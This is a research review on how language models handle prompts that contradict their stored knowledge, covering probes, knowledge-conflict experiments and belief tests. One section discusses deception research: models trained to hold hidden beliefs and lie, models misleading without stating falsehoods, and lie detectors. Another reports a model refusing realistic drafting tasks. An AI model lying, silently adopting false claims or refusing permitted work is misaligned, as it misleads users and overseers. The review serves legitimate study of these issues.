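# Do Language Models Distinguish Being Told Something from Believing It?

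## What it means for a model to be told something and to believe it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It draws on stored knowledge, which it picked up in training, and on the context, which is the text it receives when it is used. The context includes the operator's instructions (the system prompt), documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The two sources mostly agree. When the context contradicts stored knowledge, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

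Suppose a model has learned in training that Paris is the capital of France. A user gives it a document that says "The capital of France is Tokyo" and asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Tokyo". The model could now believe that Tokyo is the capital, it could be repeating the document without believing it, or it could be humoring the user. These interpretations imply different things about what the model will do next, for instance if the user then asks for a flight to the seat of the French government.

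### How a model takes in a sentence

The program splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the next steps. Each vector passes through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers at each layer and token are the model's activations. The program uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

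Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that govern these computations. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. "Paris" got into the weights this way, from many passages about France. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. Developers use it to make a model conversational, often by having people rate its replies and adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The weights don't change in ordinary use, including when the model reads the Tokyo sentence.

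What the sentence does change is the activations of the text after it. At each layer, attention computes three vectors for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The token at position $t$ then receives a weighted average of the values at its own and all earlier positions:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

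Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The better a query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the result. Each layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. When the model is about to answer the question about France, a query at the last token may match the key at "Tokyo" in the document and bring that information to the last token. Keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. In this literal sense, the two claims are stored in different places, with "Paris" in the weights and "Tokyo" in the cache. A new conversation does not have "Tokyo" in its cache unless it includes the document.

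Researchers use probes, small classifiers separate from the model, to find out what activations encode. A linear probe takes the activation vector $h$ at one layer and token and computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on statements they know to be true or false, and read $p$ as a score for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) stress in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the probe receives only the activations, not the text. They take the activations from the end of the sentence because each vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the vector at "The" cannot reflect a "Tokyo" that comes later. They compare the procedure to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

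Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the cases well but in reverse order.

### Four senses of "the model believes it"

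People who say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France may mean that it answers "Paris", that it relies on the claim and defends it, that its activations encode the claim, or that it reports believing it. A model can do some of these without doing the others. If a user supplies a document that says the capital is Tokyo, the model could answer "Tokyo" but still book the flight to Paris. A probe on its activations could score the Tokyo sentence as false, and the same model could still insist on Tokyo when the user asks what it really thinks.

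A model's answer is the easiest evidence of what it believes to record, and probably the weakest. The model can base its reply on anything in the context, and on what the context leaves out. For example, if "What is the capital of France?" follows a document about France, the model may answer it as a question about the document. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that no clever prompt can get "outside" this dependence on context to what the model really thinks.

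Reliance and defense are stricter tests. A model that believes the capital of France is Tokyo should use Tokyo when it plans the flight or estimates the distance from Berlin to the French parliament, and it should stand by the claim when someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that when a model had only read a claim in its prompt, it used the claim in related tasks but dropped it when challenged.

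Models do not always defend stored knowledge when challenged, either. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, nearly reversed the Tokyo case. They told language models that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, waited for the correction, and then pressed them with appeals to friendship and trust or with doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but offered no evidence about Spain. They did the same with four other claims, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. All eight models they tested in October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The eight successors from February 2026 held out longer, especially against the emotional appeals, but also gave way in the end. The criterion was strict, since openly suspending judgment counted as giving way and one lapse in five runs was enough to mark a turn as a failure.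 Sokol and colleagues also grant that a model that was silently playing along would have produced the same words, so their test shows that the models stopped defending the facts, but not what, if anything, changed inside them.

That is the attraction of looking at activations directly. A probe might score "The capital of France is Tokyo" as false while the model is busy writing "Tokyo". But a good score does not make the thing a probe has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements, each a matter of degree:

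- Accuracy: the readout should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so a high score for "Paris is the capital of France" goes with a low one for "Paris is not the capital of France".
- Uniformity: the same readout should work across subjects, for capitals as well as for arithmetic.
- Use: the model must draw on the representation in producing its output.

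It is easy to overlook whether a model uses the information in its activations. The activations could contain enough information to separate true from false sentences about capitals even if nothing later in the network depended on it.

The remaining sense is self-report, which is how a model answers a question about itself, such as "Do you yourself think the capital of France is Tokyo?" Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model answers such a question by inspecting its own internal state, since it only has to produce a reply that is reasonable given its training. Newer evidence is more favorable to self-report. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different outputs about the same unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease: stated probabilities, bets, and decisions with specified costs. For the most capable models, a single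 stated probability had more than 90% of the power of all the other answers together to predict a held-out answer. It was a much poorer summary for weak models. However, nothing in these tasks gave a model a reason to misreport, so the result is little evidence about models that have one.

### Whether there is anything there to call belief

Some researchers object to the word "believe". In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against loaded terms such as "knows" and "believes". On this view, a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, and "Paris" is the likely next word after "The capital of France is". The model may contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is don't mean it literally.

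Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make any. Similarly, a program trained only to predict text might do so partly by tracking which statements are true. They say "might" because accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some environments, and they call the question "largely an empirical matter". Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a system trained to predict words cannot represent the world.

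*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) raises a subtler objection. It allows talk of beliefs but attributes them to a character the model plays. On this view, a model that answers "Paris" is playing a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, and "Paris" is what such an assistant would say. The paper finds no further speaker with views of its own behind the character; it is "role-play all the way down". Its best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then has the model reveal it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it cannot have settled on one at the start.

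Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have not been fine-tuned into assistants, and they say it is unclear how such fine-tuning affects their metaphor. Their argument applies less directly to present-day assistants, which developers train hard toward one persona. But it still leaves open why the assistant's answer should count as the model's belief when the model could as readily voice a character who disagrees.

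Smolin and Wilder approach the matter from behavior. They test a position known as interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They suppose that one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs, and they keep the link between $z$ and each decision deliberately rigid:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

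The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $a_j$ is one yes-or-no decision, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for that decision. A higher $z$ can therefore only make a given choice more likely. Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ from some of a model's outputs and predict the rest. The predictions ranked 80% to 95% of cases correctly for highly capable models and far fewer for weaker ones. So "belief" is useful for prediction, at least for single decisions about one unknown. Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that these are beliefs. A model playing a character well and consistently would presumably produce the same pattern.

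The believer in the Paris example could be the model, meaning the weights, or the particular conversation that has read about Tokyo. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses something like the conversation. He describes what a user talks to as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, and he credits it with "quasi-beliefs". Smolin and Wilder found some support for separating the two. They let two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers was due to which reasoning the model had already written. Conversations with the same weights tended toward similar but not identical beliefs.

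*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats it as an error to see a model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, and also as an error to insist that it understands nothing. The measurements can be useful even while this dispute is unsettled. "Belief" is used operationally here, so saying that a model believes Paris is the capital means that it gives that result on a particular test, which has to be specified.

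### Default belief and lying

Much of the work on lie detection needs a baseline for what the model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use "default belief", which they define as a stance that the ordinary helpful-assistant persona expresses consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To check for it, they give the model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and sample five responses to the question, with the randomness setting at its standard value of 1. If the model says "Paris" all five times, Paris is its default belief, whatever it later says about Tokyo. They thus answer the role-play objection by stipulation, picking one of the many characters a model can play and measuring everything against that one. They also discard every question the assistant gets wrong, so default belief and truth always coincide in their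 data.

Under a definition from earlier work based on the philosopher Don Fallis, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead without stating any falsehood.

Applying the definition to a model requires deciding whose belief counts, and researchers decide this differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, even when the model is openly playing a conspiracy theorist. They do so for safety, because the user reads the same false content either way. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, uses a narrower rule, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adopts. Under this rule, a reply is a lie only if the model was instructed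 to deceive and answered wrongly on a statement it otherwise gets right. The broad definition makes data easier to label, but it counts pretense as lying. For studying what a model believes, it is better to separate the two and reserve "lie" for a falsehood the model presents as its own view.

### Five routes to the same wrong answer

We can use these terms to describe what might lie behind the reply "Tokyo". The table shows what we would expect in five idealized cases if someone asked again in a new conversation, without the document or other special context.

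| Case | Where "Tokyo" comes from | Fresh conversation: capital of France? | Fresh conversation: where does the French parliament meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | False training text, which left Tokyo in the weights | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Deferring to the prompt | The document, which the model treats as the authority for this task | Paris | Paris |
| Playing a part | A character or story for whom Tokyo is the capital | Paris | Paris |
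| Lying | Something in the situation that favors misleading the user | Paris | Paris |
| Trained reflex | Fine-tuning that tied this reply to this question and changed little else | Tokyo | Paris |

Removing the context doesn't distinguish deferring, playing a part and lying. In each case the model goes back to answering "Paris", which shows that it had the knowledge but not why it said something else. Telling the three apart requires knowing whether the model offered "Tokyo" as its own view, and what the reply was for. Shanahan and colleagues suggest one way to detect lying from behavior, using the example of a model that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. The dealer has to lie to each about a different thing, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch the contradiction.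 This test would miss a lie that is the same for every listener.

They also distinguish being misinformed from making things up. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will name France as champion nearly every time, because its weights store that answer. A model with no stored answer tends to give a different one at each attempt. Repeated sampling therefore shows whether a wrong answer was stored or guessed.

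The trained reflex also passes that test, which exposes a weakness in default belief as a measure. The model would answer "Tokyo" in all five samples under the assistant prompt, just as it would if it were misinformed. Only the related question reveals the reflex, because the model's other stored information about France is intact. Researchers who deliberately build deceptive models to test lie detectors run into this problem. Cooney (2026) argues in *Did you lie?* that such a test needs models that "verifiably believe the opposite of what they say". According to the accompanying post, most existing models trained for this purpose do not meet that standard. A detector that finds no lie in one of those models may be right, because the model may hold no contrary belief. Cooney therefore trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in that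 reasoning and carried over to tasks outside the training.

Training can also give a model a reason to lie. A model that has learned to mislead people about France will do so in every new conversation, so the default-belief check will wrongly record "Tokyo" as its sincere view.

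## What models answer when the prompt contradicts what they learned

Asking for the capital of France with and without a document about Tokyo is a small version of an experiment that researchers have run on thousands of facts. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any document, and treat the reply as its stored answer.
2. Write a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Put the passage in the prompt and ask the question again.
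4. Count how often the new reply follows the passage and how often it repeats the stored answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarize the counts as a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute from the passage. Suppose a model keeps its original answer on 20 questions out of 100, follows the passage on 60 and gives a different answer on the other 20. Its memorization ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The ratio excludes the 20 replies that match neither answer, so it helps to know how many such replies there were.

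The first step, establishing what a model has learned, is difficult because a single reply may be a guess. Stored knowledge can also be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when someone rephrases the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this inconsistency as a separate type of conflict, alongside contradictions among the documents in a prompt. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore asked about each candidate answer in several phrasings. They counted an answer as stored only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the alternative. This test eliminated most of the questions for weak models. For OLMo2-7B, a small open model, only 177 of about 13,700 questions remained.

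### Why the early studies seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues made their passages by swapping names. In a text about the First World War, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They asked whom the US fought, and the model still answered "Germany". The models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. The researchers used only questions that a model got right with the unedited passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases. One trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger versions of T5 gave the original answer more often than smaller ones did.

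Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, doubted passages made by replacing one name, because the rest of the text still points to the old answer. In their example, the altered passage reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write whole passages in support of a false answer. One of these makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website and a royal palace as evidence. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Xie and colleagues also gave each model its own earlier explanation, and dropped the question if the model then changed its answer, since such an unstable belief would not make a fair test.

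Models that resisted the swapped passages mostly followed the generated ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the database Wikidata, two false passages with no opposing passages lowered the memorization ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The coherence of the passages mattered, and the difference can't just be that Xie and colleagues tested newer models, because the same models were given both kinds of passage.

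But models relied more on memory again when the prompt included one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4%, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. It may also be reasonable, since the weights and one passage then support the same answer. The number of passages matters too. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) had already found that models rarely fell back on memory when a good search system supplied their passages, even though the false answers were made by swapping names. There is therefore no general answer to whether models follow memory or context.

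### How often current models follow a false document, and whether they mention it

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) is the most careful test on recent leading models. It used 86 advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health, selected because all five models tested answered them correctly at least 80% of the time, which showed that the models had the knowledge. For each question, another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option. The five models then had to choose an option and justify it in a few sentences.

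When an article supported a wrong option for a question, the models mostly chose that option. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the answers they had learned most often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so less often. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document contradicted what the model knew. Every model was more likely to keep its learned answer when its justification mentioned the conflict.

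Luo and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. In silent adoption, the more common kind, the model follows the document without mentioning a problem. In flagged adoption, which Gemini and Qwen showed most, the model points out the contradiction but follows the document anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning, which users often don't see, than in their answers, while Claude noted it more often in its answers. Flagged adoption is the clearest evidence here that a model can adopt a claim without believing it, because the model disputes the claim in its own text and then adopts it. Silent adoption is harder to interpret, because the model may have accepted the document or may simply have left out its doubts.

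The same false material also appeared in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused, especially when the stakes were high. Only these two models complied less at high stakes than at low ones. A language model did the scoring and occasionally recorded a conflict where the document was correct, so small differences between models don't mean much.

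Luo and colleagues want to protect users from errors, so they count it as a failure when a model follows a false document without comment. Longpre and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model didn't follow a false document, because its task was to report what the passage said. Both scoring rules are right for their tasks. The main difficulty in reading any of these numbers as evidence of belief is that what counts as a failure depends on the task.

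### Which instructions separate following from believing

A model may treat a question that follows a document as a reading comprehension question about that document. One way to check for this is to tell the model to ignore the document.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on five models with questions from PopQA. One question asks who directed an obscure film, and the false sentence names the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The first two rows are based on about 450 questions and the last two on 100.

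| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 98% | 99% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| The same, after the model has already given its own answer | 84% | 85% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

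The last row suggests that the 99% measures what Claude took the task to be, rather than a willingness to believe almost anything it reads. The false sentence was in the prompt in both cases, and Claude could still give its stored answer when the instruction called for it. Gemini is an even better example. It used its own knowledge when told to, although it hardly defended its earlier answer against the "new source" and so could seem to have no firm views.

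The own-knowledge prompt also included a warning that the document "may contain errors", which may account for some of the drop. The models had also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. If a model can't name a film's director on its own, the sentence in the prompt is the best information available, and using it isn't a mistake. Such gaps probably explain part of the high figures for Llama and DeepSeek. On the best-known third of the questions, Llama and DeepSeek followed the false sentence 27% and 39% of the time under the own-knowledge instruction, and Claude never did.

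The last row doesn't show what a model believes either, because the own-knowledge instruction is also part of the context. Obeying it shows that the model can distinguish the prompt from what it learned, but not which one it would rely on if it had to book the flight.

Sun and colleagues varied the task more systematically and found that models separate the sources less cleanly. Their five tasks were to copy a sentence from the passage, to answer only from the passage, to answer only from the model's own knowledge, to combine the two, and to answer from a pair of contradictory passages. Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the other tasks. Models' knowledge interfered with their use of the passage, and the passage also interfered with their use of that knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictory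 passages than on passages that agreed with its knowledge. When it was told to "ignore everything given to you" and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

That is hard to reconcile with the 6% for GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. Sun and colleagues used questions with at least two acceptable answers in the source datasets, each supported by a realistic passage. One asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, where one text indicates fishing and another IT, medicine and trading. Models presumably learned little about this, so a decent passage should influence their answers. A bare sentence naming a randomly chosen film director gives a model much less reason to change its answer. Stricter wording is unlikely to be the explanation, since Sun and colleagues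 tried phrases such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two small models and got the same pattern.

Their results also matter for other studies in this field, because researchers often use a language model to grade the answers. In one case, the passage claimed that you can treat a toothache at home, with motor oil among other things. The model under test repeated this faithfully, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o, as the grader, was supposed to compare the reply with the reference answer, but it drew on its own knowledge and marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect) than they agreed with each other (0.90).

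### Plausibility, familiarity and wording

The more believable a false passage is, the more likely models are to accept it. In the own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.7% to 71.8% when the contradictory passage was absurd, such as one attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. Adding an explanation of why the false answer was right lowered scores, in Mistral-7B's case from 18.4% to 6.4%. Luo and colleagues found that their models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This limits how much the models help users, who can spot the absurd claims themselves.

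How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it follows a contradicting prompt, though mainly after it has given its own answer. When Jeripity Venkata had the models answer first and then showed them the false sentence, Claude switched on 95% of obscure questions and 72% of well-known ones. When it saw only the false sentence, it nearly always followed it in both groups. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 keynote paper, reports that how changeable or disputed a fact is predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Models are harder to persuade about changeable facts, even though these are the facts for which people most need a model to accept a newer document.

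In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as "The capital of France might be London" and "Isn't London the capital of France?" After each version of this claim, they asked the model whether Paris is the capital of France and, separately, whether London is. The model counted as following the context only if it answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, which rules out models that say "no" to everything. They measured the context-following rate, which is one minus the memorization ratio.

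Averaged over 16 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, these wordings raised or lowered uptake significantly:

| More uptake | Less uptake |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so …") | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, …") |
| Commands ("Remember that …") | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes …") |
| Formal language | Hedges ("might be") |
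| Appeals to an authority | Questions |
| Emotional appeals | |
| Suppositions ("Suppose …") | |

Most of these results are what one would expect from a listener who considers how strongly the speaker vouches for a claim. The exception is suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", which were among the more effective wordings even though the speaker doesn't vouch for the claim at all. The obvious explanation is that the models accepted the supposition for the sake of the exercise and answered as if it were true, as a person would. But a model that had been persuaded would give the same yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell from them which happened.

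Instruction-tuned models generally followed the false claims less than their base models did, and larger Llama and Gemma models followed them less than smaller ones. Qwen was an exception to both patterns. It is unclear how far the results apply to leading models, which are much larger. In the study by Luo and colleagues, a more formal presentation made Sonnet 5 less likely to go along and hardly affected the other models.

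### Whether models separate belief from fact in other speakers

"My brother believes the capital of France is London" is evidence of what the brother believes, but it is very little evidence about France. Models rarely adopt the claim in such sentences, which suggests that they make this distinction, but other researchers have tested this directly.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, wrote 13,000 questions, in 13 tasks, about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, the user states a belief ("I believe that …") and asks the model whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. On this task, GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy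 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The newer models in the study got 95% right when the false belief was someone else's, compared with 62.6% when it was the user's, so it would be hasty to conclude that they have no concept of a false belief. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the models tended to correct the fact instead of acknowledging the belief. That looks more like a habit of correcting users than an inability to recognize false beliefs. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.2% to 63.6% on false beliefs when the question included the word "really". This fits the same reading, since "Do I really believe that?" can easily be taken as an invitation to reconsider. Dolan also reports that the models had a weak grasp of the rule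 that people can only know things that are true, which a habit of correcting users explains less well. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are both well behind the current models, so their scores may be a poor guide to the models in use now.

Phrases such as "John thinks" can also mislead by implying that John is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open models on stories in which a character may or may not know where an object is. About a third were sensitive to what the character could know. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the text said "John thinks" than when it described where John looks.

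These tests concern beliefs that someone reports. A speaker can also express a belief just by asserting something, which is closer to a model repeating a false document. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a sheet of paper.

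In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues, in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 11 open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 distinguish being told something from believing it. They put 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed" into the form "p, but I don't believe that", attributed them to someone called Robin, and asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When the researchers made Robin a pupil who reads the statement from a worksheet and then adds a comment of her own, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and 40 if they didn't.

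Two controls show that the models responded to whether Robin was vouching for the words, and not only to the classroom setting. A coherent sentence gained only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without it. "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin doubts something she has not read out, lost 4 points with reasoning and gained 10 without it.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models get there by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differ in what is true, what evidence Robin has, what she believes and whether she is asserting anything. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said the sentence. For a listener who reasons about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should fit together:

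$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s)$$

$S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that Robin says sentence $u$ in situation $s$, $P(s)$ is how likely the situation was beforehand, and $L(s \mid u)$ is how likely the listener thinks the situation is after hearing the sentence. If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out.

Most of the models judged the same sentence differently as speakers and as listeners. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most models had her say that it is not safe, so they let her assert what she believes even against her evidence. They ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, the same models accepted her situation as one in which someone might say that sentence. Depending on the model family, the models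 as listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their speaker ratings had ruled out, and between 27% and 58% when they reasoned first.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and apply it as a rule. Moore's name appears in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku, which supports this conclusion, although such reasoning may not show how a model reached its verdict. The study compares each model only with itself on this part of the test, so without ratings from people, it is hard to know how much of the inconsistency is specific to language models.

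## How the network picks between prompt and memory, and whether it records the choice

A model that answers "Tokyo" after reading a false document may have retrieved "Paris" but not used it, or it may never have retrieved it. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have examined the layers between the prompt and the answer.

Some researchers fit probes to the activations. This evidence is only correlational, since the network may not use what a probe finds. Other researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether the answer changes, which gives causal evidence. They set a component's output to zero (ablation), replace it with the component's output on another prompt (activation patching) or add a chosen vector to it (steering).

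### Where a conflict becomes detectable

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted its stored answer. At each of the model's 32 layers, they fitted a linear probe to the activations just before the model wrote the first token of its answer, to distinguish the two kinds of passage. The probes did no better than guessing in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layer 14.

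The next set of probes used only the contradicting passages and predicted which answer the model would give. These probes kept improving until about layer 16, and they can be used to estimate which source the model will use before it writes anything. Zhao and colleagues infer that the network first registers the conflict and then selects a source.

That order is plausible, but these probes can't establish it, because information may be easy to read at one layer and have its effect at another. Also, the main results come from passages made by swapping names, so a probe could partly be detecting odd text rather than a conflict with what the model has stored.

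Contradictions within a model's own memory appear in much later layers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on biographies that gave the same person two different universities. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflict didn't make the model's predictions less certain until about layer 40.

### What a contradicting text does to recall

When a model recalls a fact about something named in a prompt, the feed-forward networks (the small networks that transform each token separately) first add information about it at the tokens of its name. Attention heads at the end of the prompt then pick out the part that answers the question. A sentence in the prompt that contradicts the fact could interfere with this recall, or it could outweigh the recalled fact without interfering.

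Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence of interference in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models false sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo" and then asked about the same building, either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory for 2% of the named buildings and 83% of the pictured ones. Most of the other models also relied more on memory for pictures, usually by a smaller margin, but the larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference.

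To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the false sentence. The model's preference then shifted strongly toward the stored answer. When they also restored the feed-forward networks' outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Reading the contradiction therefore weakens recall by changing those outputs. The model needs more layers to identify the subject from a picture than from a name, and by then the feed-forward networks involved in recall have already run. When the researchers inserted the picture's late-layer activations at the first layer, the models followed the false sentence much more often.

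So when a model answers "Tokyo", the fact that the answer is "Paris" is still in its weights, but the model may retrieve less of it into its activations than in a conversation without the document. The causal experiments covered only three fairly small models and one-sentence contradictions, so this may not hold for larger models or longer documents.

Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which, in more than 60% of cases, six models given a passage abandoned an answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question. Drawing on another earlier study, Jeripity Venkata attributes this to attention heads that fail to retain the text and feed-forward networks that overwrite it with stored knowledge. These faults seem to better explain why a model ignores a document than why it ignores its memory.

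### Attention heads that serve both sources

Earlier researchers divided attention heads into "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. If heads kept these roles, removing the context heads would be a simple way to recover what a model has stored. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this on a small model from the Gemma family with questions about capital cities. For each component $M$, they measured the average change in the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

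$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid x,\ do(M = \alpha M)) - P(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $do(M = \alpha M)$ means multiplying the component's output by $\alpha$ and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the component.

Removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely when the prompt didn't conflict with it, but more likely when a coherent paragraph argued for a false capital. The results were mixed when the prompt contained a single false sentence.

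Individual heads also changed roles. Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. For two of them, removal lowered that probability after a false paragraph. Removing one of these two raised it by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* concludes that the earlier finding of heads that promote one source does not generalize well.

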